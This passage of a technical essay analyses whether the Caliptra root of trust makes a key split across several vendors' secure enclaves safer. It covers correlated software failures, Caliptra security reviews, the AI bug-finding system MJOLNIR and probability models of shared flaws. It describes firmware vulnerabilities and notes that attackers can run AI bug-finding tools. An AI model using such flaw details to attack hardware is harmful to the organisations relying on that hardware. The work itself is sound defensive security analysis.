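If each vendor wrote its own root of trust, the company would like to assume that flaws in one vendor's design were unrelated to flaws in another's. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption for ordinary software in an experiment published in 1986.

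The researchers gave one specification to 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with one another. Every program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

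Six of the 27 programs made no errors, and the average failure rate across all 27 was about 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with high statistical confidence.

Some of the shared failures came from the same misconception. Several students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers.

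Algirdas Avižienis and colleagues at UCLA had developed N-version programming, a method that runs several separately written programs and takes a majority vote. Its supporters objected to the experiment, arguing that the students hadn't followed the method fully and that better testing would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 that they had tested only whether separately written programs fail independently, and hadn't claimed that having several versions was useless.

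In their own data, using different programs helped. Averaged over every possible group of three programs, two or more failed together on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 702 in a million for a single program. A majority vote therefore failed about 19 times less often than one program. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, it would have failed more than 600 times less often. Three copies of one program would have given no improvement. Losing the company's key also takes two failures out of three, so the comparison is closer than it might seem.

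Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. The chance that two teams' programs both fail on a random input is then

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over all inputs and Var is the variance. The first term on the right is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. In practice some inputs are harder than others, so separate programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never communicate.

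In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended this to teams that work in different ways. If θ_A and θ_B describe two methods, the chance of a joint failure is

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. The company therefore gains more from two different kinds of roots of trust than from two similar ones built by separate teams. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, while the OpenTitan boot stage that MacDonald and colleagues scanned is written in C, so the two should have somewhat different kinds of bugs.

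The company can't use the experiment to estimate how often security chips will fail together. It tested student programs from the 1980s, not hardware roots of trust, and it used random inputs. An attacker would search for the rare inputs on which two designs both fail. But separately designed security hardware does sometimes fail together. TEE.fail worked on both Intel's and AMD's TEEs because both encrypted memory deterministically.

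### Does open code get its flaws found?

Reviewers have found many flaws in Caliptra, mostly because companies with an interest in the project paid for the work. Microsoft hired NCC Group for the 2023 review, and NVIDIA's security team found one of the 2026 flaws. Four of the five people behind the AI search for bugs did the work while at Google. Publishing the code lets these companies share the results, which would be much harder with private designs. Quarkslab, for instance, tried to examine a few firmware updates for hardware TPMs and found them encrypted.

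#### The 2023 review

*Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants spent 30 person-days on the NCC Group review of the firmware. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) identifies the version as 0.9, which preceded the 1.0 release. Of their 26 findings, the consultants rated none critical, two high risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational.

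One of the high-risk flaws was in the ROM. Caliptra checked firmware with a hashing engine it shared with the host chip. The ROM didn't reliably confirm that it had sole control of the engine, so a malicious host could interfere and cause Caliptra to check a clean firmware image but run a malicious one. The other high-risk flaw could let changes in one component's identity record affect the measurements used for another's.

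By mid-October the developers had fixed every finding except one informational item, whose risk they accepted. Fixing the ROM flaw before manufacture was far more useful than fixing it afterwards would have been.

Caliptra's firmware contains hundreds of blocks of Rust code marked "unsafe", where the language's usual memory protections don't fully apply. Kisliakov and colleagues had time to review only those that seemed most exposed. They also found gaps in the countermeasures against glitching, and compared adding such protections by hand across a large codebase to playing whack-a-mole.

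CVE-2026-11835, the ROM flaw disclosed in August 2026, is the same type of bug. It also lets Caliptra run firmware that differs from the firmware it checked. Developers introduced it in a later version, so the 2023 reviewers couldn't have caught it.

#### MJOLNIR

In November 2026, MacDonald and colleagues described MJOLNIR, a group of AI agents that looks for bugs in roots of trust. Ordinary bug-finding tools often rely on crashes to detect bugs, but a missing permission check doesn't cause a crash. MJOLNIR therefore starts with a short description of what the project is meant to protect and from whom.

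One agent studies the project and writes a summary. Others then examine the source code, one file each, and report possible bugs. Another agent merges the duplicates, and a sceptical reviewer tries to reject each remaining report. For each report the reviewer can't reject, an agent writes a test that triggers the bug through the project's own tools, using only inputs an attacker could control. The reviewer then checks that the test is fair and doesn't, for example, change the code it should test.

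Caliptra's maintainers judged the results for the Runtime without knowing which system had produced them. They confirmed all 24 findings from three runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 10 of a sample of 12 with Gemini 4 Argon, and all three findings with Claude Sonnet 5.5. When a single agent used Gemini 3.8 Flash, they confirmed between 67% and 79% of the findings they checked.

Those figures depend partly on what counts as a bug. More than one maintainer labelled 56 of the findings from MJOLNIR and the comparison systems, and the maintainers agreed on only about half of them, no better than chance. One maintainer gave less weight to a missing countermeasure if an attacker couldn't exploit it on its own. MacDonald and colleagues resolved the disputed cases by checking the source code and threat model again, and counted 20 of the 26 as real.

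Across all the projects, maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown: 46 in Caliptra, 8 in OpenTitan and 10 in OpenPRoT. But 37 of the Caliptra findings came from repeated runs on the Runtime, and nobody removed duplicates between runs. All three models reported some of the same bugs, so the number of separate bugs must be lower than 64.

#### How many are left?

MJOLNIR missed at least half of the 34 known bugs that MacDonald and colleagues tested it on, all of which developers had fixed after the two Gemini models' training data ended. It found 10 with Flash and 17 with Argon, while the best single agent found 7 and 12. Flash had initially flagged 18, but MJOLNIR's own reviewer dismissed eight of them, including CVE-2026-11835, perhaps the most serious of the flaws for the split key.

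Repeated runs also kept producing new results. Five runs with Flash on the Runtime reported 25 different issues, of which 16 appeared in only one run and 5 in exactly two. Ecologists estimate the number of species in a forest from similar data, using a formula by Anne Chao:

total ≈ 25 + (4/5) × 16² / (2 × 5) ≈ 45

So the same tool with the same model might eventually report at least 45 issues in 12,500 lines of code. The estimate is rough because MacDonald and colleagues matched issues by their location in the code, and some unconfirmed issues may be false alarms. It also excludes bugs the model would never detect. Even so, a single clean-up won't have removed most of the flaws.

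### Who benefits more from better bug-finding?

Attackers can run such tools too. MJOLNIR's code is public, and a run on Caliptra's Runtime cost about $180 with Flash, $31 with Argon and $8 with Sonnet. The Argon runs took less than two hours and ended with about 23 findings each. The NCC Group review produced 26 findings in 30 person-days, but it examined a different version and a wider range of code. MacDonald and colleagues argue that attackers can already use general-purpose models to write exploits, so a tool that helps maintainers does more good than harm.

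That is persuasive for code that vendors haven't shipped yet. MJOLNIR has scanned more than 800 proposed changes in three repositories over four months, so developers can fix a bug before any chip contains it. But once firmware is in use, defenders have to fix each bug and distribute the update, while an attacker needs only one bug that is still exploitable.

Public fixes can help attackers. Only 5 of the 34 known bugs have CVE numbers, so a vendor that waits for published CVEs would miss the other 29. Anyone can find those 29 in the project's list of code changes. Some of the fixes for these bugs are minor hardening measures, but others correct flaws that let a less privileged component on the chip use commands that Caliptra should reserve for privileged components.

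A shared design is riskiest in the ROM. At least 10 of the 34 bugs are in ROM code, and any chip made with that code keeps them for life. The developers check a ROM with the best tools available before production, but attackers can study it for years afterwards with better ones. In the same code, Argon found 17 of the known bugs and Flash found 10. If a later model finds a serious flaw in a ROM that several vendors have shipped, all their chips with that ROM become vulnerable at about the same time, and replacing them is the only complete repair.

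A private ROM ages in the same way, and it has probably had less review. But an attacker has to obtain its code, perhaps by extracting it from a chip, and any flaw they find affects only one vendor. Signal's split-key system assumes that its operators can replace compromised machines before an attacker breaks every kind of hardware. That assumption is reasonable if attackers break vendors' ROMs one at a time, but it fails if one flaw compromises them all.

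### When the mathematics fails

Vendors with entirely different designs still use the same few cryptographic algorithms. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so even correct code has them. The statement names no algorithm and describes no immediate threat to the public. It says the weaknesses don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (The Straits Times) reports that the US National Security Agency called the recent discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

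It isn't known whether the weaknesses affect Caliptra. They would be serious if they affected ECDSA, the older of Caliptra's two signature methods for identity keys. An attacker who could work out an ECDSA private key from the public key in a certificate could imitate a chip without touching it, or forge a vendor's signature on a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. Private roots of trust that rely on ECDSA would fail too.

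Chips with Caliptra 1.x have only ECDSA identity keys. An update can't give them a post-quantum identity, because the ROM creates those keys. Version 2.0 added a second set of identity keys for ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards. Version 2.x can also check firmware with LMS, a signature method that depends only on a hash function.

The extra signatures help only if the company requires both. It must apply the same rule to the vendor's signature on the IDevID certificate, or an attacker could forge that signature and make up the rest of the chain.

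New mathematics can weaken post-quantum methods too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affects no production systems, and Caliptra uses ML-DSA, which relies on a different mathematical problem from HAWK. But the attack is a reason to keep ECDSA alongside ML-DSA instead of replacing it.

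Adding a second algorithm also adds shared code. One of the 34 known bugs is a missing check in Caliptra's firmware for verifying ML-DSA signatures, a bug that version 1.x couldn't have had. Version 2.x is less exposed to a breakthrough against one algorithm, but its vendors share more circuits and firmware that could contain a mistake.

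## What does Caliptra add to a key split across vendors?

Caliptra makes a split key safer if an attacker must defeat both Caliptra and the TEE to get a share. If defeating Caliptra is enough, it can make the key less safe, because one flaw may expose shares on several vendors' chips. Ordinary attestation is closer to the second case, since anyone who can forge a chip's attestation can collect its share without defeating the TEE.

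There are no reliable failure rates for these chips, so every probability in this section is invented. The comparisons matter more than the individual results.

### How shared failures change the odds

Suppose each of three vendors' TEEs has a 10% chance of failing during the useful life of the model, and the failures are independent. Any two shares reveal the key. If q is the chance that an attacker gets a given share, the chance of getting at least two is

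3q²(1 − q) + q³

With q = 0.1, this is 2.8%, compared with 10% if the company had put the whole key in one TEE.

Engineers who design backup equipment have long known that such figures are too optimistic. In 1975 Karl Fleming proposed the beta-factor model for safety systems in nuclear plants. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all similar components at once. If a component fails with probability Q, all of them fail together with probability βQ, and that component fails on its own with probability about (1 − β)Q.

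With Q = 0.1, increasing β from 0 to 0.1 raises the chance of losing all three TEEs from 0.1% to about 1.1%, but raises the chance of losing at least two only from 2.8% to 3.3%. A common cause adds the most risk where an attacker would otherwise have to break many TEEs separately.

The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause affects either every component or none. The TPM flaws of 2026, for example, affected AMD and Intel but not every vendor. Plant engineers can estimate β from records of past breakdowns, but no comparable records exist for attacks on roots of trust.

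### If forging an attestation is enough

Suppose all three chips contain Caliptra, and there is a 2% chance that someone finds a flaw that lets them forge attestations from all of them. The attacker then gets the key either through that flaw or by breaking two TEEs:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.028 ≈ 4.7%

Suppose each vendor has a private root of trust instead, and each root has a separate 5% chance of failing. An attacker gets a share if either the TEE or the root fails, so q = 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145, and the chance of losing the key is 5.7%. The key is safer with Caliptra in this comparison, and would remain so until the chance of a common flaw reached about 3%.

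That result is too favorable to Caliptra because it assumes that Caliptra never fails on one vendor's chip alone. Vendors can make mistakes when they connect it to the rest of the chip. If each chip also has a 3% chance of such a failure, the total rises to 6.3%, which is worse than with private roots. With a 2% chance of a common flaw, Caliptra does no worse than private roots only if the chance of a separate failure stays below about 1.9% per chip. Caliptra therefore has to be more reliable than a private root to make up for being shared, with an overall failure rate of about 3.8% against 5%.

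The threshold matters even more. This table uses the original figures: a 2% chance of a common flaw in Caliptra and a 5% failure rate for each private root.

| Roots of trust in the three chips | Any two shares reveal the key | All three shares needed |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra in all three | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Caliptra in two, a private root in one | 5.5% | 0.43% |
| Caliptra in one, private roots in two | 5.0% | 0.25% |
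| Private roots in all three | 5.7% | 0.30% |

If an attacker needs only two of the three shares, the choice of roots makes little difference to the risk. Replacing Caliptra with a private root in just one chip raises the risk slightly, because a common Caliptra flaw still exposes two shares and the private root is weaker. If the attacker needs all three shares, the same replacement cuts the risk to about a fifth. Caliptra in all three chips would then be safer than three private roots only if the chance of a common flaw were below about 0.2%.

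Real attestation chains mostly work this way, but not every Caliptra flaw is so powerful. An attacker can use the ROM flaw disclosed in August 2026 only after taking over other firmware on each vendor's chip, so the figures for Caliptra are closer to a worst case for that kind of flaw.

### If the attacker must defeat both

Caliptra helps more when it is a second approval. Suppose the company withholds a share unless Caliptra's record is clean, and an attacker can get the share only by compromising the host and falsifying that record. The benefit then depends on how often an attack that compromises the host also compromises Caliptra.

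If Caliptra fails in 80% of host compromises, an attacker gets a given share with probability 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, and the key with probability 1.8%, a modest improvement on 2.8% without Caliptra. If Caliptra instead fails independently of the host, with a 10% chance, the probability drops to 1% for each share and 0.03% for the key.

An attacker needs two shares to get the key, so the risk to the key falls roughly with the square of the share of host compromises that also compromise Caliptra. If that proportion is 50% instead of 80%, the risk is 0.7%.

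A flaw that defeats Caliptra on every chip does much less damage in this role. A 2% chance of such a flaw raises the best result from 0.03% to 0.09% and barely changes the 1.8%. Even if Caliptra fails everywhere, the attacker still has to break two TEEs, so the company is no worse off than with the TEEs alone.

Until the company hands over a key share, attestation provides some independent protection, because an attacker who exploits a known bug in the host's firmware must also falsify Caliptra's record. In passive mode, though, an attacker can use a single bug in the host's ROM to compromise the host and falsify the record.

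Caliptra also has a feature designed as a second approval for firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* calls it a local verifier. The host's own root of trust checks each firmware image's signature as usual, then has Caliptra check whether the image's hash is on a separately signed list of up to 127 images. The keys for the list are meant to be independent of those for the host's firmware, so someone who steals one set still can't get altered firmware past both checks. The chip's owner must sign the list, but the vendor's signature is optional.

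This protects well against stolen keys but poorly against a compromised host root. The host's root can withhold the list or disregard the answer, and CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra 1.x can't enforce the answer. The host can also supply the hash instead of having Caliptra compute it.

### If Caliptra holds a share itself

A company that can find only two suitable vendors might be tempted to count Caliptra as a third party. It would split the key into three shares, any two of which reveal the key, and put one in the first vendor's TEE, one in the Caliptra on the same chip, and one in the second vendor's TEE.

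Suppose Caliptra falls in 80% of the cases where its host is compromised, and in 2% of the cases where the host is sound. There are two ways to lose the key:

- The first host fails, and so does its Caliptra or the second host: 0.1 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 8.2%.
- The first host is sound, but its Caliptra and the second host both fail: 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.18%.

The total risk is 8.4%, nearly as high as keeping the whole key in one TEE. Splitting the key in two and requiring both hosts would have reduced the risk to 1%. Almost all the difference comes from the dependence between Caliptra and its host. If Caliptra had a 2% chance of failing whatever happened to the host, the total would be 1.4%.

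The arrangement doesn't give the company much of a backup either. If the first chip fails, both of its shares are lost, and the one remaining share isn't enough.

Requiring all three shares would lower the risk to 0.8%, slightly below the risk with two hosts alone. An attacker would then need Caliptra's share from the first chip as well as both hosts' shares, and could no longer use Caliptra's share in place of the second host's.

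### Can Caliptra 2.x hold a share or control access to one?

Caliptra 2.x has no documented way to keep a key share through a restart, but it can help control access to one stored elsewhere. CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra "does not seal secrets directly". Sealing means encrypting a secret so that a chip can recover it only in an approved state.

The closest thing to storage in the core design is the cryptographic mailbox, a set of commands that lets other parts of the chip use Caliptra's encryption engines. When a component creates a key this way, Caliptra returns the key encrypted, and the component has to pass it back for each use. An encrypted key can contain up to 512 bits, enough for a share of a 256-bit key. But Caliptra generates a new random encryption key at every reset, so the old encrypted keys become useless and the company would have to send its share again.

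CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.1* lists services for hashing, key derivation, encryption, random number generation, signatures and key exchange. It doesn't list secret sharing, so some other component would have to combine the key shares.

#### Using a separate TPM

Caliptra can control access to a secret stored in a discrete TPM. The TPM releases the secret only if the host can sign with a particular leaf key, and Caliptra lets the host use that key only while the chip's measurements match it. If someone boots the chip with different firmware, and that firmware's true hash reaches Caliptra, the key changes and the TPM does not release the secret.

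Normal updates cause the same refusal. Suppose a processor boots microcode A and then updates to B and C without restarting. Its leaf key reflects the history A, B, C. After the next restart it boots C directly, so the history is just C and the leaf key is different. CHIPS Alliance's solution is for the host to request the public key for a history of just C from Caliptra before the restart, then seal the secret again under that key. Caliptra can't predict the key for a different version of its own firmware, so the host has to install that version first.

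This keeps a share safe from someone who takes the TPM or swaps the firmware on disk. It protects less against a compromised host, which may be able to get the share by reporting false hashes or by reading it from memory after the TPM releases it.

#### Requiring several keys for a drive

L.O.C.K., the storage feature in Caliptra 2.1, comes closest to splitting control of a key. A self-encrypting drive encrypts its contents with a media encryption key. Caliptra can bind that key to several intermediate keys, each protected by its own access key, so that someone with only one access key can't unlock the data. CHIPS Alliance's runtime specification lists separate commands for creating, enabling and mixing these intermediate keys.

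Other standards are moving in the same direction. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Storage Feature Set* (2026) covers "multiparty authorization" for media encryption keys, and *OCP LOCK Integration* (Halvorsen, Lundin and Andersen, 2025) refers engineers to a talk on using it with Caliptra 2.1. The company could have one party in the cloud and another in its own offices, each holding an access key for the drive that stores the encrypted model.

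L.O.C.K. isn't a general way to protect a split key because it is for storage drives, and CHIPS Alliance describes its purpose as letting cloud companies reuse old drives instead of destroying them. Caliptra also has to deliver the unlocked media key to the drive's controller, and CHIPS Alliance makes the controller's designers responsible for the key from then on.

The other, more serious limit is that Caliptra's Runtime briefly holds a copy of the media key under a single layer of encryption while it unlocks a drive. If malicious firmware gets that copy, it can release the media key to the controller without any of the access keys. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells the firmware to erase the copy immediately after use. So the requirement that several parties take part depends on one piece of shared firmware working correctly.

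### Who controls the pieces?

Different hardware doesn't help much if one person can log in to all of it. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang et al., 2022) examines this problem for any system that splits a secret among several machines. Its first example is a developer who puts shares on virtual machines at several cloud companies. The developer administers all of them, so an attacker who steals the developer's password gets every share.

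The safest option is to have separate organisations run the machines, but this is slow to set up. Meta told a conference that it initially took months to add a new advertiser to a system that splits data between Meta and the advertiser. Companies that look after cryptocurrency often split a signing key across several hardware security modules, but a single company installs and maintains them all, and customers can't check the setup.

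Dauterman and colleagues propose letting users audit the machines instead. Each share goes to a different kind of TEE, and each TEE runs a small fixed program that loads the developer's code inside a sandbox. Before it runs an update, the fixed program records the new code's hash in a log that nobody can rewrite. A user fetches every TEE's log and compares them. If at least one TEE is uncompromised, a secret change on the others shows up as a mismatch.

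The prototype ran a signing program in which each machine uses its own share of the key, and the full key never exists in one place. Producing one machine's part of a signature took 15.8 milliseconds, compared with 10.2 without the TEE and sandbox. The tests used only Amazon's Nitro, so they measure the method's overhead but not the benefit of mixing vendors.

They also identify two weaknesses that apply directly to Caliptra. First, few companies make secure hardware, so a system with many shares has to put several on the same kind, and one exploit may then compromise all of those shares. Second, auditing the code doesn't protect against a bug in it. They say developers need different implementations or formal verification for that. Caliptra's developers have chosen one implementation, with some formal verification.

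Signal put the idea of mixing TEEs into practice with its split recovery keys, which Dauterman and Fang later worked on. But Signal's users need their keys only occasionally, while the company with the AI model has to use its key every time it loads the model, so the risk is different.

Suppose one of the three hosts collects the shares and decrypts the model. If that host fails, the attacker gets the key at once. If it doesn't, the attacker can still break the other two:

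0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10.9%

This is slightly worse than never splitting the key at all. The hosts could decrypt jointly, as the prototype signs jointly, so that no machine has the whole key. But the decrypted model would still be in the memory of the machines that run it. Splitting the key protects the stored model and limits which machines can run it and when, but it can't protect the model from a machine that is already running it.

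### Making the shares more independent

The company can't change what is inside the chips, but it can choose which chips to use and what to demand from them.

- Ask each chip for two attestations, one from Caliptra and one from the vendor's own security engine. If an attacker has to forge both, and the two fail independently at the rates used above, the chance of losing the key falls from 4.7% to 2.9%, almost the same as for the TEEs alone. This only works on chips where the vendor has kept its own root, and the two certificates should come from separately held signing keys. Otherwise a thief could forge both with one key.

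- Use a different root of trust for at least one share, and set the threshold so that the shares behind Caliptra aren't enough by themselves. The company should count by ROM release, since two versions of Caliptra may not have the same flaws. The price of a high threshold is that one dead chip can make the key unrecoverable, so the company needs an offline backup, which it then has to guard.

- Keep one share on the company's own premises and make it necessary for every recovery. Dauterman and colleagues include a similar machine in their design, run by the developer without any secure hardware. No flaw in Caliptra or in any vendor's TEE would then be enough to recover the key from its shares. The machine has to be online whenever a chip needs the key, though, and anyone who wants the model will attack it too.

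- Send shares only to chips on a list made at installation, so that an attacker can't collect one with a chip bought elsewhere.

- Divide control of the machines. Separate cloud accounts, administrators and firmware-signing keys stop one stolen password or key from undoing the work of choosing three vendors.

- Choose vendors whose chips come from different factories and suppliers. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) treats bugs in a design separately from the trust a user places in its manufacture, including that nobody kept a copy of the root secret. Vendors that share Caliptra can still differ on manufacture, so this diversity is available even when the design is common.

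- Refresh the shares regularly. In the two-out-of-three scheme, the chips can agree on a new random number b and add b, 2b and 3b to their shares. The key stays the same, but an old share from one chip and a new share from another no longer reveal it. An attacker who breaks one vendor in March and another in September gets nothing, provided the chips erased their old shares. Against a flaw that opens two vendors' chips on the same day, refreshing doesn't help, and the company has to move its shares before anyone uses the flaw.
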